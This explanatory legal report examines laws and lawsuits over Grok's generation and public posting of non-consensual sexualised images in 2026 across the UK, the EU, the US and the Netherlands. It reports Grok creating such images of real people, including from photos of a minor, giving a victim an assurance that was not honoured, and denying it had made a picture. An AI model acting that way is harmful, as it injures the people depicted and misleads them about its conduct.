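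The two questions can also have different answers for different companies. When Microsoft's chatbot Tay posted racist messages on Twitter in 2016, Twitter would have had a strong claim to immunity because it was hosting another company's words, but Microsoft could not have made that argument. X could argue today that Grok's replies come from xAI, a separate provider. That argument would be harder to make now that X and xAI belong to the same group, although Villanueva notes that running both the platform and the model doesn't automatically defeat immunity.

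If a user copies a false answer from ChatGPT into a post on X, the responsibilities are easier to separate. The user chose to publish the answer, and X, as an ordinary host, has its strongest case for immunity. OpenAI did not post anything, so there is little reason to say it publicly adopted the answer, although its model generated it.

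## Laws on sharing and laws on creation

Many statutes on sexual images and online safety apply only once an output reaches other people, but some newer ones apply when a person makes the image or merely asks for it. Suppose a man uses the Grok app to make a fake nude picture of a colleague and keeps it on his phone. Nobody else sees the picture, so it misleads no one, and no platform hosts a copy that it could take down. If he had asked @grok for the same picture in a public thread, he and X could both have been breaking the law.

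### Why Ofcom could investigate X but not the Grok app

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 gives Ofcom, the media regulator, power over services where users share content with one another, search services, and services that publish pornography. X belongs to the first group. Ofcom (2026) explained in an update of 3 February that a chatbot falls outside all three groups if people can interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search several websites or databases for its answers, and it can't generate pornography.

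Even when the Act covers a chatbot, it may not cover everything the chatbot generates. The duties in Part 3 to deal with illegal content and protect children apply to AI output only if users share it with each other or come across it through search. Part 3 therefore doesn't cover a picture that someone generates in a one-to-one chat without a web search and doesn't share. Part 5 may still apply if the picture is pornographic, but it requires age checks to keep children from seeing such material and doesn't protect the person shown.

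The man's picture would therefore come under Part 3 in a thread but not in the app. So Ofcom could open an investigation into X in January, but said in February that it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images, though it was still considering whether xAI had broken the age-check rules. The app's "Share on X" button apparently made no difference, because Ofcom's test is whether people can share a picture with other users of the chatbot. A picture posted to X becomes part of X's service instead.

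*Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, explains that content shared on a platform counts as user-generated whether a person or an algorithm made it. Calling an AI-made picture the user's work would help X's Section 230 defence in the United States, but it brings the picture within X's duties under the UK Act.

### Ofcom's investigation of X

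Ofcom judges whether platforms have taken appropriate steps, but doesn't tell them which posts to remove. When it opened the case on 12 January, it listed the steps required of X (Ofcom, 2026). X must assess the risk that people in the UK will see illegal content, and update that assessment before making any significant change to the service. It must take appropriate steps to keep people from seeing "priority" illegal content, which includes non-consensual intimate images and child abuse material. It must also remove illegal content swiftly once it knows about it.

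The duty to assess risk before making a change is closely relevant to X's launch of one-click image editing in December 2025. If X did not update its risk assessment first, it broke the Act even before anyone misused the feature. Ofcom has not yet said whether X updated the assessment in time.

In October Ofcom narrowed the case. According to its case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), last updated on 14 October, Ofcom had found that accounts without a verified age could sometimes open pornography on X that should have been behind an age check. This happened only in specific conditions and was not directly related to the reports about Grok. X fixed the problem, and Ofcom stopped pursuing the child-protection duties for now, without making a finding on them. The case still covers the illegal-content duties, which matter most for Grok's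 pictures of adults.

The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content despite moderation speed* (2026) reported that the case had entered a new phase, in which Ofcom would decide whether X had met its duties. Ofcom's own update is more cautious and indicates that it was still gathering evidence. It had not yet issued a provisional notice of contravention, which sets out its case against a company. If it does, X can respond before Ofcom makes a final decision, so any fine is at least two steps away. Ofcom planned another update before the end of 2026.

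The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of the company's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases of continuing non-compliance, Ofcom can also ask a court to order internet providers to block the site. Ofcom has said it is unlikely to do this routinely because of the effect on freedom of expression.

A second British regulator can look beyond shared pictures, so it can also investigate the standalone Grok app. On 3 February the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened an investigation into X and xAI. It is examining how the companies developed and deployed Grok, whether they processed personal data lawfully, and whether they had safeguards against generating harmful pictures from that data.

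### The offence of creating or requesting a picture

Sharing an intimate image without consent, or threatening to, was already a crime in England and Wales. On 6 February 2026, section 138 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 came into force and added two offences, one for creating a fake intimate image of an adult and one for requesting it.

A person commits the creation offence by intentionally making what appears to be a photograph or film of another adult in an intimate state, if that adult doesn't consent and the maker doesn't reasonably believe that they do. The man with the picture on his phone has probably committed this offence, even if he never shows it to anyone. Someone who only adjusts a real intimate photograph, for example by changing the background, doesn't commit the offence, because the result shows nothing intimate that the original didn't.

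Asking for a picture is enough to commit the request offence, so a man could be guilty even if Grok's filter rejected his request. It is also an offence to ask that a picture, if made, include or leave out something in particular, whether or not someone else has asked for the same thing. This wording fits the threads on X, where strangers took turns making a picture of the same woman more revealing.

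It is less clear how much of January's abuse the new offences would have covered. Their definition of an intimate state comes from the existing offence of sharing and covers sexual acts and exposed breasts, buttocks or genitals, including parts visible through transparent clothing or covered only by underwear. Many of January's requests were for bikinis, and lawyers could dispute whether a bikini is close enough to underwear.

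Output visibility could also matter for the request offence, which covers a request directed to a particular person and one made "available to one or more persons (or people generally)". A post that tags @grok easily fits the second description because anyone can read it, whereas a prompt typed into the app goes only to software. If Grok produces the picture, the user has probably committed the creation offence anyway, so this difference matters little. If Grok refuses a prompt in the app, a prosecutor would have to argue that the prompt was a request to a person, perhaps the company that runs Grok. That argument may well succeed, because "person" in British statutes normally includes companies, but a prosecutor wouldn't need it for a public post.

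Years can pass before anyone finds a private picture. Magistrates' courts normally can't try a case that begins more than six months after the offence. For these two offences, prosecutors have up to three years to start a case, provided they do so within six months of receiving enough evidence. The maximum sentence is currently six months in prison, a fine or both. Someone who can prove a reasonable excuse has a defence.

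These offences target the person who makes or requests the picture. The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on 29 April, added rules for companies. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* (2026) describes new offences, for companies as well as individuals, concerning AI tools that generate intimate images or child abuse material. The Act also requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a report and block re-uploads, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties as crime bill* (2026). Unlike the takedown rule, which only helps once a picture has reached a platform, the offences for AI tools can apply before anyone has shared anything.

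### The plan to regulate standalone chatbots

The Crime and Policing Act also gave ministers the power to close the gap that stopped Ofcom from investigating the Grok app. When Hanson and Levitt (2026) proposed the power for the government in March, they explained in their *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that services had no duties under the Online Safety Act if they drew answers only from their own model and didn't let users share content. Under the new power, ministers can require such services to reduce the risk from illegal AI-generated content and the risk that people will use the service to commit certain crimes.

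Ministers have not yet used it. On 8 December 2026 the government opened a consultation on which services to include and what to require of them. It is consulting on how to close the gap, not whether to, according to Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026). The consultation runs until 26 January 2027, and the government has promised regulations later that year, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). The proposals also cover generators of images, video and audio, and tools that act on a user's behalf.

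The department points out that two chatbots posing a similar risk can currently have different legal duties because they work differently. It also acknowledges that private chats make harm harder for parents and regulators to find. New duties won't change that, so Ofcom will have to test the chatbots itself or demand the companies' records.

### The Digital Services Act and Grok on X

The European Union's Digital Services Act puts its heaviest duties on very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. X is one of these platforms. Article 34 requires these companies to identify and assess the systemic risks from the design, functioning or use of their services every year, and before they introduce a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, to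 children and to people targeted by gender-based violence. Article 35 requires the companies to take reasonable and effective measures to reduce these risks, which can include changing the design of their services.

The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and disseminates it to the public, meaning to a potentially unlimited number of people. A chatbot that answers one person at a time doesn't obviously do that, although one that searches the web might count as a search engine. The Act therefore fits @grok much better than it fits the standalone app.

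On 26 January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of bringing Grok's features to its users in the EU. The Amsterdam District Court quotes the Commission's announcement that the risks "appear to have materialised", exposing people in the EU to serious harm. The Commission was concerned about manipulated sexual images, some of which might be child abuse material, but opening an investigation is not a finding that X broke the law.

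As in Ofcom's case, the Commission doesn't need to prove that any one picture was illegal. It could rely on the lack of a proper assessment before the launch and on X's response once the pictures began to spread. The maximum fine is 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The Act sets no deadline for finishing such a case. The Commission's first case against X opened in December 2023 and led two years later to a €120 million fine over misleading blue checkmarks, advertising records and researchers' access to data.

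Other governments acted faster and less selectively. Simmons & Simmons reports that Indonesia and Malaysia blocked access to Grok altogether. A block stops both private and public pictures, but it also stops every harmless use.

### Publishing and removal under the TAKE IT DOWN Act

The main federal statute in the United States applies to sharing. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to use an online service to knowingly publish an intimate picture of an identifiable person without consent. It covers real pictures and "digital forgeries", meaning fakes that a reasonable person could not tell from a real picture. For a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended or caused harm, and that the picture was not a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the picture shows a child.

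The man with the picture on his phone has published nothing, so he has not committed this offence. He could still commit a crime under the Act by threatening to publish the picture in order to frighten or extort his colleague. The Act therefore covers some blackmail even if the picture is never published, but it does not cover making the picture.

It is harder to say who publishes a picture that @grok posts. The requester knows that the reply will be public but hasn't seen the picture. The company's software posts it, but perhaps no employee knows that it exists. A prosecutor would probably have an easier case against a requester who explicitly asked for a nude than against the company, because the request shows what the requester expected. The case against someone who saw the picture and reposted it would be easier still.

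Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such pictures within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted, and to make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this rule, which covers services that mainly provide a public forum for content from users. X clearly is one. If this duty had applied to X in January, a woman could have demanded the removal of a picture that @grok posted under her photograph without having to establish who its author was.

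But the duty begins with her request, and a woman who doesn't know about a picture can't report it. Even if she does report it, most of a thread's readers leave within a day, before the 48-hour deadline. The Act also defines intimate pictures narrowly, as those showing sexual conduct, certain bodily fluids, or uncovered genitals or female nipples, among other things. A bikini edit usually shows none of these, so the Act would not have covered much of what X's users saw in January.

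### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

Minnesota's law, by contrast, applies to the company that provides the tool. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* calls it the first in the country to prohibit online services from offering tools that make convincing fake nudes of real people. The Minnesota Legislature's *An act relating to commerce; prohibiting access to nudification technology* forbids anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service from letting users "nudify" a picture with it or nudifying one for them. It also bans advertising such a service.

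Nudifying means altering or generating a picture of an identifiable person so that it shows an intimate part that the original didn't. The picture must be "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" the body part belongs to the person shown. The law applies even if nobody shares the picture, so it would cover the Grok app as well as @grok. It uses the definition of intimate parts in Minnesota's criminal code, which includes the inner thigh as well as the breasts, buttocks and genital area. A picture that replaces a woman's trousers with a bikini could therefore fall under this law even though the TAKE IT DOWN Act would not cover it.

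The law makes no exception for consent. It forbids a company to offer an AI undressing tool even to a performer who uses it on a photograph of herself. This makes the law easier to apply, because the company can't claim in its defense that it thought the person had agreed. It also makes the law more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, because the law prohibits some pictures that wrong nobody.

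The Act exempts services that require technical skill from the user, which it defines as the substantial use of individual skill and judgment by a human who directs or controls the output. Presumably, an editing program in which someone has to paint a false body by hand would qualify, while Grok, which needs only a one-line request, would not. Programs that combine manual editing with an AI button are harder to classify.

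Someone whose picture a service has nudified can sue for up to three times their actual losses, including mental anguish, plus punitive damages and legal fees. The state's attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The attorney general's role matters most for private tools, because victims can't sue if they don't know the picture exists.

The law does not change Section 230, so xAI could still raise it as a defence. That defence looks weaker here than in a defamation case, because a claim that xAI's tool made a picture doesn't depend on anyone having published it.

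The law passed by 197 votes to one and took effect on 1 August 2026. xAI sued on 27 July and asked for a temporary order blocking it, which the judge refused on 31 July. On 4 September the judge also refused a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked the law for the duration of the case. *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes two of the reasons. xAI sued nearly three months after the law was signed, which suggested to the judge that it didn't fear irreparable harm. The judge also found that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State", noting that xAI did not dispute the state's interest in curbing the generation of such pictures.

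The same press release describes the law as a ban on "the publication of AI-nudified images", but the law's text is broader. The difference could matter in the free-speech case, because a ban on a tool also restricts people who never publish anything. The law does not currently restrict xAI because of the appeals court's hold.

### Offlimits v. xAI

A Dutch court applied existing law to the generation of images. On 26 March 2026, a judge in Amsterdam ruled for Offlimits, an anti-abuse foundation, in a case against xAI and the two companies that run X. Offlimits had asked the court to stop Grok from producing child abuse material and images that undress real people without their consent.

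For real people, Offlimits relied on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A photograph of a recognisable person is personal data, and xAI processes that data when Grok edits the photograph, so it needs a lawful basis. Offlimits showed the judge a video that Grok had made from a photograph of a real man. Grok had not checked whether he had agreed to appear undressed. The judge provisionally found that this breached the man's rights under the GDPR, and the reasoning did not depend on anyone having posted the video.

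The GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activities, so someone who generates a picture and keeps it private might argue that they are exempt. That exemption doesn't cover the company whose tool they use. Data protection law can therefore apply more easily to the company than to the user.

Claims based on personal data don't cover invented people, who have no such data. Child abuse material can show children who don't exist, so Offlimits relied on general Dutch tort law for that part of the case. The judge held that generating such material, or making it possible, violates unwritten standards of proper conduct in society.

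The companies argued that users generate the pictures and Grok is only their tool. In a lawsuit for damages, the judge might have had to decide whether that was right. But Offlimits wanted an order to stop, so the judge only needed to know who could prevent the pictures. xAI controls what Grok can do, so it was the right party to address, whether or not it was also liable for the pictures. Seeking an order to stop avoids most of the dispute over authorship, but it leaves the targets without compensation.

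The companies also said they shared Offlimits' aims and had already made such pictures impossible. But they had told the court that nobody could technically guarantee complete compliance. Offlimits had made its video on the same day that the companies' lawyers categorically denied that Grok could produce such material. The judge concluded that there was reasonable doubt about the safeguards and that the promise had to be backed by a penalty.

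The orders treat the three companies differently:

- xAI may not generate or distribute sexual pictures that undress people living in the Netherlands without their express consent. It also may not produce, distribute, offer, display or possess child abuse material there.
- X's Irish company, which runs the platform in Europe, may not offer Grok on X while Grok breaches either of those prohibitions.
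- X Corp., the American company, has a similar ban, but only for pictures that undress people living in the Netherlands. The judge had no jurisdiction over fictional pictures that it distributes elsewhere.

The orders against X depend on how closely X and Grok are integrated. X had not shown that its checks on distribution were stricter than Grok's checks on generation. The judge saw reason to think that if Grok could still make a picture, users could easily share it on X.

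Each company faces a penalty of €100,000 for each day it does not comply, up to €10 million. Each must also tell Offlimits in writing how it has complied. The judgment is interim, so a court could reach a different result after a full trial. But the judge made it enforceable immediately, so an appeal would not by itself suspend the orders.

### What triggers each law

The table shows what triggers each law and whether that law covers a picture that never leaves a private chat. For the Digital Services Act, the entry in the last column is an inference from the Act's definitions.

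| Law | Trigger | Who has to answer for it | Does it cover a private picture? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online Safety Act, Part 3 (UK) | Failure to assess or reduce the risk from shared or searchable content | The platform or search service | No, until ministers make new regulations |
| Offences of February 2026 (England and Wales) | Creation, or a request for it | The person who makes or requests the picture | Yes |
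| Digital Services Act (EU) | Failure to assess or reduce systemic risk | Very large platforms and search engines | Probably not |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (US) | Sharing, a threat to share, or failure to remove on request | The person who publishes or threatens to; the platform for removal | No, unless someone threatens to publish it |
| Nudification law (Minnesota) | Creation | The company that provides the tool | Yes, but the law is on hold |
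| GDPR, as applied in Amsterdam | Creation or sharing, if the picture shows a real person | xAI, and X while it offers Grok | Yes |

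## Lawsuits that treat public posting as a design defect

The TAKE IT DOWN Act lets a woman have a fake nude picture of herself removed, but it gives her no right to damages. *Defective by Design* (Baldocchi, 2026) explains that victims have usually been able to sue only the person who made the picture, because Section 230 shields platforms. That person may be anonymous or have no money. Several people targeted using Grok have therefore sued xAI, arguing that it released a badly designed product.

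A design defect is a flaw in how a product is built that makes it unreasonably dangerous, such as a fuel tank that ruptures in minor crashes. A lawsuit over a design defect may avoid Section 230 because it targets the product rather than anything the company said, and so doesn't depend on treating the company as a publisher. The plaintiff also doesn't have to argue, as in a defamation case, that an obvious fake is a statement of fact.

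### What a plaintiff has to prove

Plaintiffs generally have to show that the harm was foreseeable and that the design caused it. In many states they must also identify a safer design that the company could feasibly have used.

The standard for proving a design defect varies by state. In New York, according to Baldocchi, a plaintiff must show that the product was not reasonably safe and that its design was a substantial factor in her injury. Jurors weigh the product's usefulness against its dangers and can consider whether a safer version was possible. A Texas statute requires proof of a feasible alternative that would have prevented the injury, or significantly reduced the risk of it, without substantially impairing the product's usefulness. California law is more favorable to plaintiffs. Once a plaintiff shows that the design caused her injury, the company may have to prove that the design's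 benefits outweighed its risks.

For Grok, the safer design could simply be to return each picture privately. xAI would struggle to argue that this was infeasible, because Grok already did it in the app and on grok.com.

The nature of the injury is a bigger obstacle. Product liability law developed around physical goods that hurt people or damaged their property. xAI could argue that a chatbot is a service, and that humiliation isn't the kind of harm this law covers. In the Character.AI case, Judge Conway treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions within it. That distinction helps plaintiffs who object to how Grok delivers pictures more than those who object to the pictures themselves.

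The plaintiff doesn't have to be a customer. Courts have long let bystanders sue over defective products, for example when a car with bad brakes hits a pedestrian. A woman who has never used Grok could therefore sue over what it did with her photograph.

### Three lawsuits over platform features

In 2016 Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend began impersonating him on Grindr, a dating app for gay men. Over several months, more than a thousand men came to Herrick's home and workplace expecting sex. Herrick sued Grindr, arguing that the app was defective because it lacked safeguards against impersonation. In *Herrick v. Grindr* (2019), a federal appeals court in New York upheld the dismissal of his case. The judges reasoned that the safeguards mattered only because they would have made it harder for the former boyfriend to post fake profiles or easier for Grindr to remove them, so they treated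 the claim as a complaint about publishing his content.

In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that Section 230 did not bar a negligent design claim against Snap. Three young men in Wisconsin had died in 2017 when their car left the road at more than 110 miles an hour, and parents of two of them sued. One of the men had opened Snapchat shortly before the crash. The app had a Speed Filter that displayed how fast a user was moving, and some users believed they would get a reward for passing 100 miles an hour. The filter could encourage someone to speed even if he never sent the picture. The court reasoned that Snap could have made the app safer without changing or monitoring anything its users posted.

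Massachusetts sued Meta in 2023 over Instagram features such as infinite scrolling, autoplay and notifications, which the state says keep children on the app compulsively. The state sued under consumer protection and public nuisance law, not product liability. In 2026 the state's highest court rejected Meta's argument that Section 230 barred the case. The court separated claims about the features from claims about content. Endless scrolling can keep a child up at night whatever the posts are about. The court let the lawsuit continue but did not decide whether the features had harmed anyone.

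### St. Clair v. xAI

Carrie Goldberg, the lawyer who represented Herrick, also represents Ashley St. Clair, an influencer who has a child with Elon Musk. St. Clair sued xAI in New York on 15 January 2026. She brought nine claims, including negligence, design defect and manufacturing defect, according to The Independent's *Ashley St. Clair sues Elon Musk’s xAI*. She alleged that Grok is "unreasonably dangerous as designed", The Verge reported.

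St. Clair alleges that Grok made sexual pictures of her as an adult and altered a picture of her as a child to put her in a string bikini. She says she warned xAI about the pictures and received an assurance from Grok that it would not alter her images again without her explicit consent, but the company kept letting users make more. If she can prove the warning, xAI can hardly argue that later pictures of her were unforeseeable. Grok's assurance would matter less because it didn't commit the company.

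She also calls Grok a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right that the general public shares. Ars Technica's *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue* reports that Goldberg wants xAI to change Grok on every platform, not only on X, and that a successful nuisance claim could lead a court to order this. But the Restatement's comments distinguish a public right from an individual's right not to be assaulted or defamed. xAI can argue that the right not to be undressed in a picture belongs to each woman separately, no matter how many women are affected.

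The court rulings so far have been about procedure. xAI had the case moved to federal court and sued St. Clair in Texas the same day, claiming that its terms of service required her to bring any dispute there. Ars Technica reported that those terms had changed the day after she told the company of her plans. In January, the New York judge denied her request for an emergency order against further pictures and asked why the case should not go to Texas, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI's Removal* (2026).

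The judge later ordered the transfer. Mealey's reported that in July the judge refused to delay it while St. Clair asked an appeals court to intervene, because she had not shown she was likely to succeed. xAI has also asked the Texas court to let its own lawsuit against her continue, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*.

The move could also affect whether St. Clair's design argument succeeds. In *Doe v. MySpace* (2008), the federal appeals court that covers Texas rejected a claim that a social network should have had better safety measures to protect a girl from a man she met through it. The judges treated this as an attempt to hold MySpace liable for publishing its users' communications. St. Clair can answer that Grok, unlike MySpace, made the harmful material itself. But a federal court in Texas would be less receptive to her argument than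 one in California, where *Lemmon* binds federal trial judges.

### The San José class action

A South Carolina woman filed the other main lawsuit on 23 January 2026. She had posted a fully clothed photograph of herself on X, and the next day she found that Grok had publicly posted a version showing her in a revealing bikini. According to the *Class Action Complaint* (2026) by her lawyers, Berger Montague, X at first refused to remove the picture, Grok denied making it, and more than a hundred people saw it before X took it down on the third day.

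The complaint lists four defects in Grok's design. It says that Grok had no safeguard against creating sexualised or revealing pictures of people without their consent, that its process led it to create such pictures, that it distributed them, and that it could not delete its own posts when the person shown asked. The last two concern visibility. As safer alternatives, her lawyers propose better safeguards, barring Grok from publicly posting deepfakes on X, and enabling it to delete them.

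The plaintiffs also give several reasons why xAI should have foreseen the harm. In July 2025, shortly before xAI launched its image generator, an employee posted that the company "urgently" needed engineers and researchers for its safety team. The next month, the generator produced topless videos of Taylor Swift for a reporter who hadn't asked for nudity. X had hosted sexual deepfakes for years, so connecting an image generator to it carried an obvious risk. These facts seem strong enough to support the foreseeability argument, but a jury would still have to decide whether the design was defective.

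The lawsuit now has four plaintiffs. An Ohio woman says Grok posted at least six altered pictures of her over two days, and a New Jersey man found two altered versions of his shirtless photograph. The fourth plaintiff, called South Carolina Roe in court papers, says her father used Grok to make sexual images from pictures of her as a minor. KQED reported that nobody shared those images on X.

On 30 July, Judge P. Casey Pitts let the plaintiffs keep their names secret because their fears of harm and retaliation were reasonable, according to Kim (2026), in *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. If they had been named, the lawsuit could have exposed them to a larger unwanted audience than the one they were suing over.

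xAI also asked Pitts to send the case to Texas and to pause it during related criminal proceedings. It said the three plaintiffs who use X had each clicked "Got it" twice on a notice about new terms and kept using their accounts. Their lawyers replied that xAI had no screenshots of the sign-up screens and had not established which plaintiff saw which. Pitts has since refused both requests, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*, so the case continues in California.

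Other judges in the same district have disagreed about whether to enforce such terms. xAI pointed out that three had already enforced X's requirement to sue in Texas. But in *Skaggs*, the lawsuit over Grok's alleged tracking of private conversations, the judge refused a transfer because the user had not received "reasonably conspicuous notice" of the requirement, PPC Land reported. A target who has no account has a simpler argument against the requirement, because she never agreed to any terms.

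No court has yet found that Grok is defective, or that it caused any plaintiff's injury.

### Whether posting is a feature or an act of publishing

Since *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), courts have described publishing as deciding whether to publish, withdraw, postpone or alter material. That definition covers both posting a picture and deleting it, so xAI could argue that the plaintiffs have relabeled a complaint about publishing as a design defect. The harm from automatic posting also depends on what the picture shows, whereas Snapchat's filter could encourage speeding whatever was in the photograph.

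The plaintiffs can answer that they object to a delivery rule that software applies regardless of what a picture shows. No editor at xAI chose to publish the South Carolina woman's picture. xAI could return every picture privately without inspecting any of them, just as Snap could remove its filter without reading anyone's messages.

Both arguments are reasonable, and the outcome may depend on how plaintiffs word the alternative design. If xAI must keep Grok from posting deepfakes, it has to identify them and hold them back, which looks a lot like editing. A rule against automatically posting any picture is easier to defend as a design choice. But it would also affect harmless pictures, so xAI could argue that it makes Grok less useful. The demand that Grok delete pictures on request is the hardest to separate from publishing, because Herrick lost partly over a similar demand.

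Even if the plaintiffs lost this argument, they could still overcome Section 230 by showing that Grok created the pictures, whereas Herrick's former boyfriend wrote the fake profiles himself. But the same argument would apply equally to pictures that Grok returned privately, so public posting would have done little to help the plaintiffs.

The San José lawyers' other claims may make it harder to present posting as just a feature. They also sued for defamation, which requires publication, and accused xAI of creating and disseminating false images. The defamation claim doesn't defeat the design claim, because federal rules allow plaintiffs to argue inconsistent theories in the alternative, but xAI can still use it to argue that both claims are about the same act.

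### What private return would have prevented

Returning the output privately would have helped with some of the injuries the South Carolina woman alleges more than with others. The second column is an inference, since no court has considered the question.

| What she alleges | Would private return have prevented it? |
|---|---|
| More than a hundred people saw the picture | Yes, unless the requester then posted it |
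| She feared that her employer or coworkers would see it and think it was real | Probably, because she might never have learned of it |
| She lost about five hours of unpaid work reporting the picture, explaining it to people and coping with the stress | Probably, for the same reason |
| She was disgusted by the thought of what the requester was doing with it | Only if she never found out |
| She fears copies and more explicit versions | Partly; the requester would still have the picture and could ask for more |

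The picture had no markings showing that Grok had made it, so people were most likely to believe it, as she feared, if they saw a copy outside the thread. A requester who receives a picture privately can still share such a copy.

xAI could argue that he would have posted it anyway. He had, after all, asked for it in public. But the survey by Powell and colleagues suggests that a sizable group of people never share the pictures they make. That doesn't tell a jury what this particular requester would have done, but it gives the plaintiff some support for saying that he might have kept the picture to himself. She may not have to prove that private return would have prevented all her distress, only that public posting was a substantial factor in it.

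The uncertainty is a bigger problem for a class action, where common questions usually have to outweigh individual ones. One requester might have posted his picture within seconds, while another might have looked at it and closed the app. The claim about missing safeguards is easier to bring for a whole class, because a filter that blocked the pictures would have protected every target from both the requester and the audience.

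Faster deletion would have helped less, because some people may already have seen the picture by the time she woke up and found it.

According to Newsday, St. Clair said she feared the people who viewed the pictures, but also that her nightmare would never stop "so long as Grok continues to generate these images of me". Returning the pictures only to the user who requested them would leave her fewer viewers to fear, but it wouldn't stop Grok from making them.

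Keeping Grok from posting on X would have made no difference for South Carolina Roe, because the father she accuses did not need a public reply. Her design claim therefore has to concern what Grok would generate. Another law firm, Lieff Cabraser (2026), has filed a separate class action with a similar claim for three people whose photographs Grok allegedly turned into child sexual abuse material. The suit alleges that people made such material partly through outside apps that licensed xAI's technology. Keeping Grok from posting on X would not affect those apps.

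Virginia and Oregon also blame xAI's design choices in lawsuits filed in November, but they rely on consumer protection law. Rankin (2026) reports in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* that Virginia alleges the companies misrepresented their safeguards and that users could still make sexualized images in the app and on the website after the January restrictions. Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation. The company responded that it had promptly tightened protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that those people should be prosecuted.

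## Ways to limit visibility and what each gives up

A company can act before its model generates anything, between generation and posting, or after an output is public. Acting earlier can prevent more harm, but it usually affects more harmless requests.

| Measure | When it acts | What it can stop | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment or identity rule | Before the request | Casual and anonymous abuse | Abusers who pay |
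| Consent from the person shown | Before generation | Edits of people who have not agreed | Photographs the service can't link to that person |
| Stricter filter for public output | Around generation | Recognisable abuse in threads | Disguised requests, and anything made in private |
| Private return | Before posting | Automatic display to the target and her followers | The picture itself, which the requester can share |
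| Preview | Before posting | Results the requester didn't want | Results the requester did want |
| Delay or review | Before posting | Errors and abuse that a reviewer recognises | Whatever the reviewer misses |
| Limits on reach | After posting | Wide circulation | Display to the target and others in the thread |
| Target's power to block or delete | Before or after posting | Repeated abuse and continued display | Copies, and pictures she doesn't know about |

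### Private return and previews

X's "Edit image with Grok" button already returns pictures privately, and X could make @grok do the same for pictures alone. Only about 2.5% of the conversations in the spring study included a picture from Grok, so the rest, including the fact-checks, could stay in the thread.

Requiring users to press "Share on X" before a picture becomes public would also make it easier to say who published it, because the user would have seen the picture and posted it under their own name or pseudonym. But people who take turns editing a joke picture in a thread would need an extra step each time, and a target might never learn that a picture of her exists.

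A smaller change is to show the requester a preview, which they can post or discard. That would catch an answer to the wrong question, or nudity that nobody requested. It would not have helped the users who asked Grok who shot Charlie Kirk, because they couldn't tell that the name was wrong. A preview might even help someone trying to humiliate a woman, since he could discard the failed edits and post only the most degrading one.

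### An illustrative calculation

These numbers are illustrative, not estimates of what happens on X. Suppose users make 10,000 harmful image requests and the model complies with 50% of them. If images are public by default, 5,000 are posted. If they are returned privately, the model still creates 5,000, but only 500 become public if requesters later share 10% of them.

| Scenario | Requests | Compliance | Share made public | Images created | Images made public |
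|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public default | 10,000 | 50% | 100% | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Private return | 10,000 | 50% | 10% | 5,000 | 500 |
| Private return, and losing the audience halves requests | 5,000 | 50% | 10% | 2,500 | 250 |
| Private return, and privacy doubles requests | 20,000 | 50% | 10% | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Private return, with more sharing | 10,000 | 50% | 60% | 5,000 | 3,000 |
| Private return, with more requests and more sharing | 20,000 | 50% | 60% | 10,000 | 6,000 |
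| Public default with a stricter filter | 10,000 | 5% | 100% | 500 | 500 |

If compliance stays the same, returning images privately makes fewer of them public as long as the factor by which requests grow, multiplied by the share rate, is below one. At 10% sharing, requests would have to grow tenfold to cancel the benefit. At 60%, a doubling more than cancels it (2 × 0.6 = 1.2).

The 10% figure could be far too low. In the survey by Powell and colleagues, up to two-thirds of the people who had taken or created a sexual image without consent had also distributed one. But this is a proportion of people, not images, so it includes someone who shared only one picture out of fifty.

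Creating an image also does some harm, which a count of public images leaves out. Suppose each image does one unit of harm by existing and *b* more units if it becomes public. The public default then causes 5,000 + 5,000*b* units. If privacy doubles requests and sharing stays at 10%, private return causes 10,000 + 1,000*b*. Private return is better only if *b* is above 1.25, meaning that making an image public adds more than 1.25 times the harm of creating it. The Swiss pupils ranked public humiliation as worse than private but didn't say how much worse, so nobody has measured *b*.

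The filter in the last row, which would have to be very good, leaves as many images public as basic private return does and also prevents 90% of the images from being created.

### X's restrictions and what testers found

X and xAI tightened Grok's rules several times in January 2026. The companies told the Amsterdam District Court that they had strengthened the filters against sexual images of children around 4 January. Around 9 January they limited image generation through @grok to paying subscribers. On 14 January X announced that @grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. DW reported that this rule applied to subscribers too. The companies said that by 20 January they had put further safeguards for real people in place worldwide, covering @grok, grok.com and the chatbot inside X.

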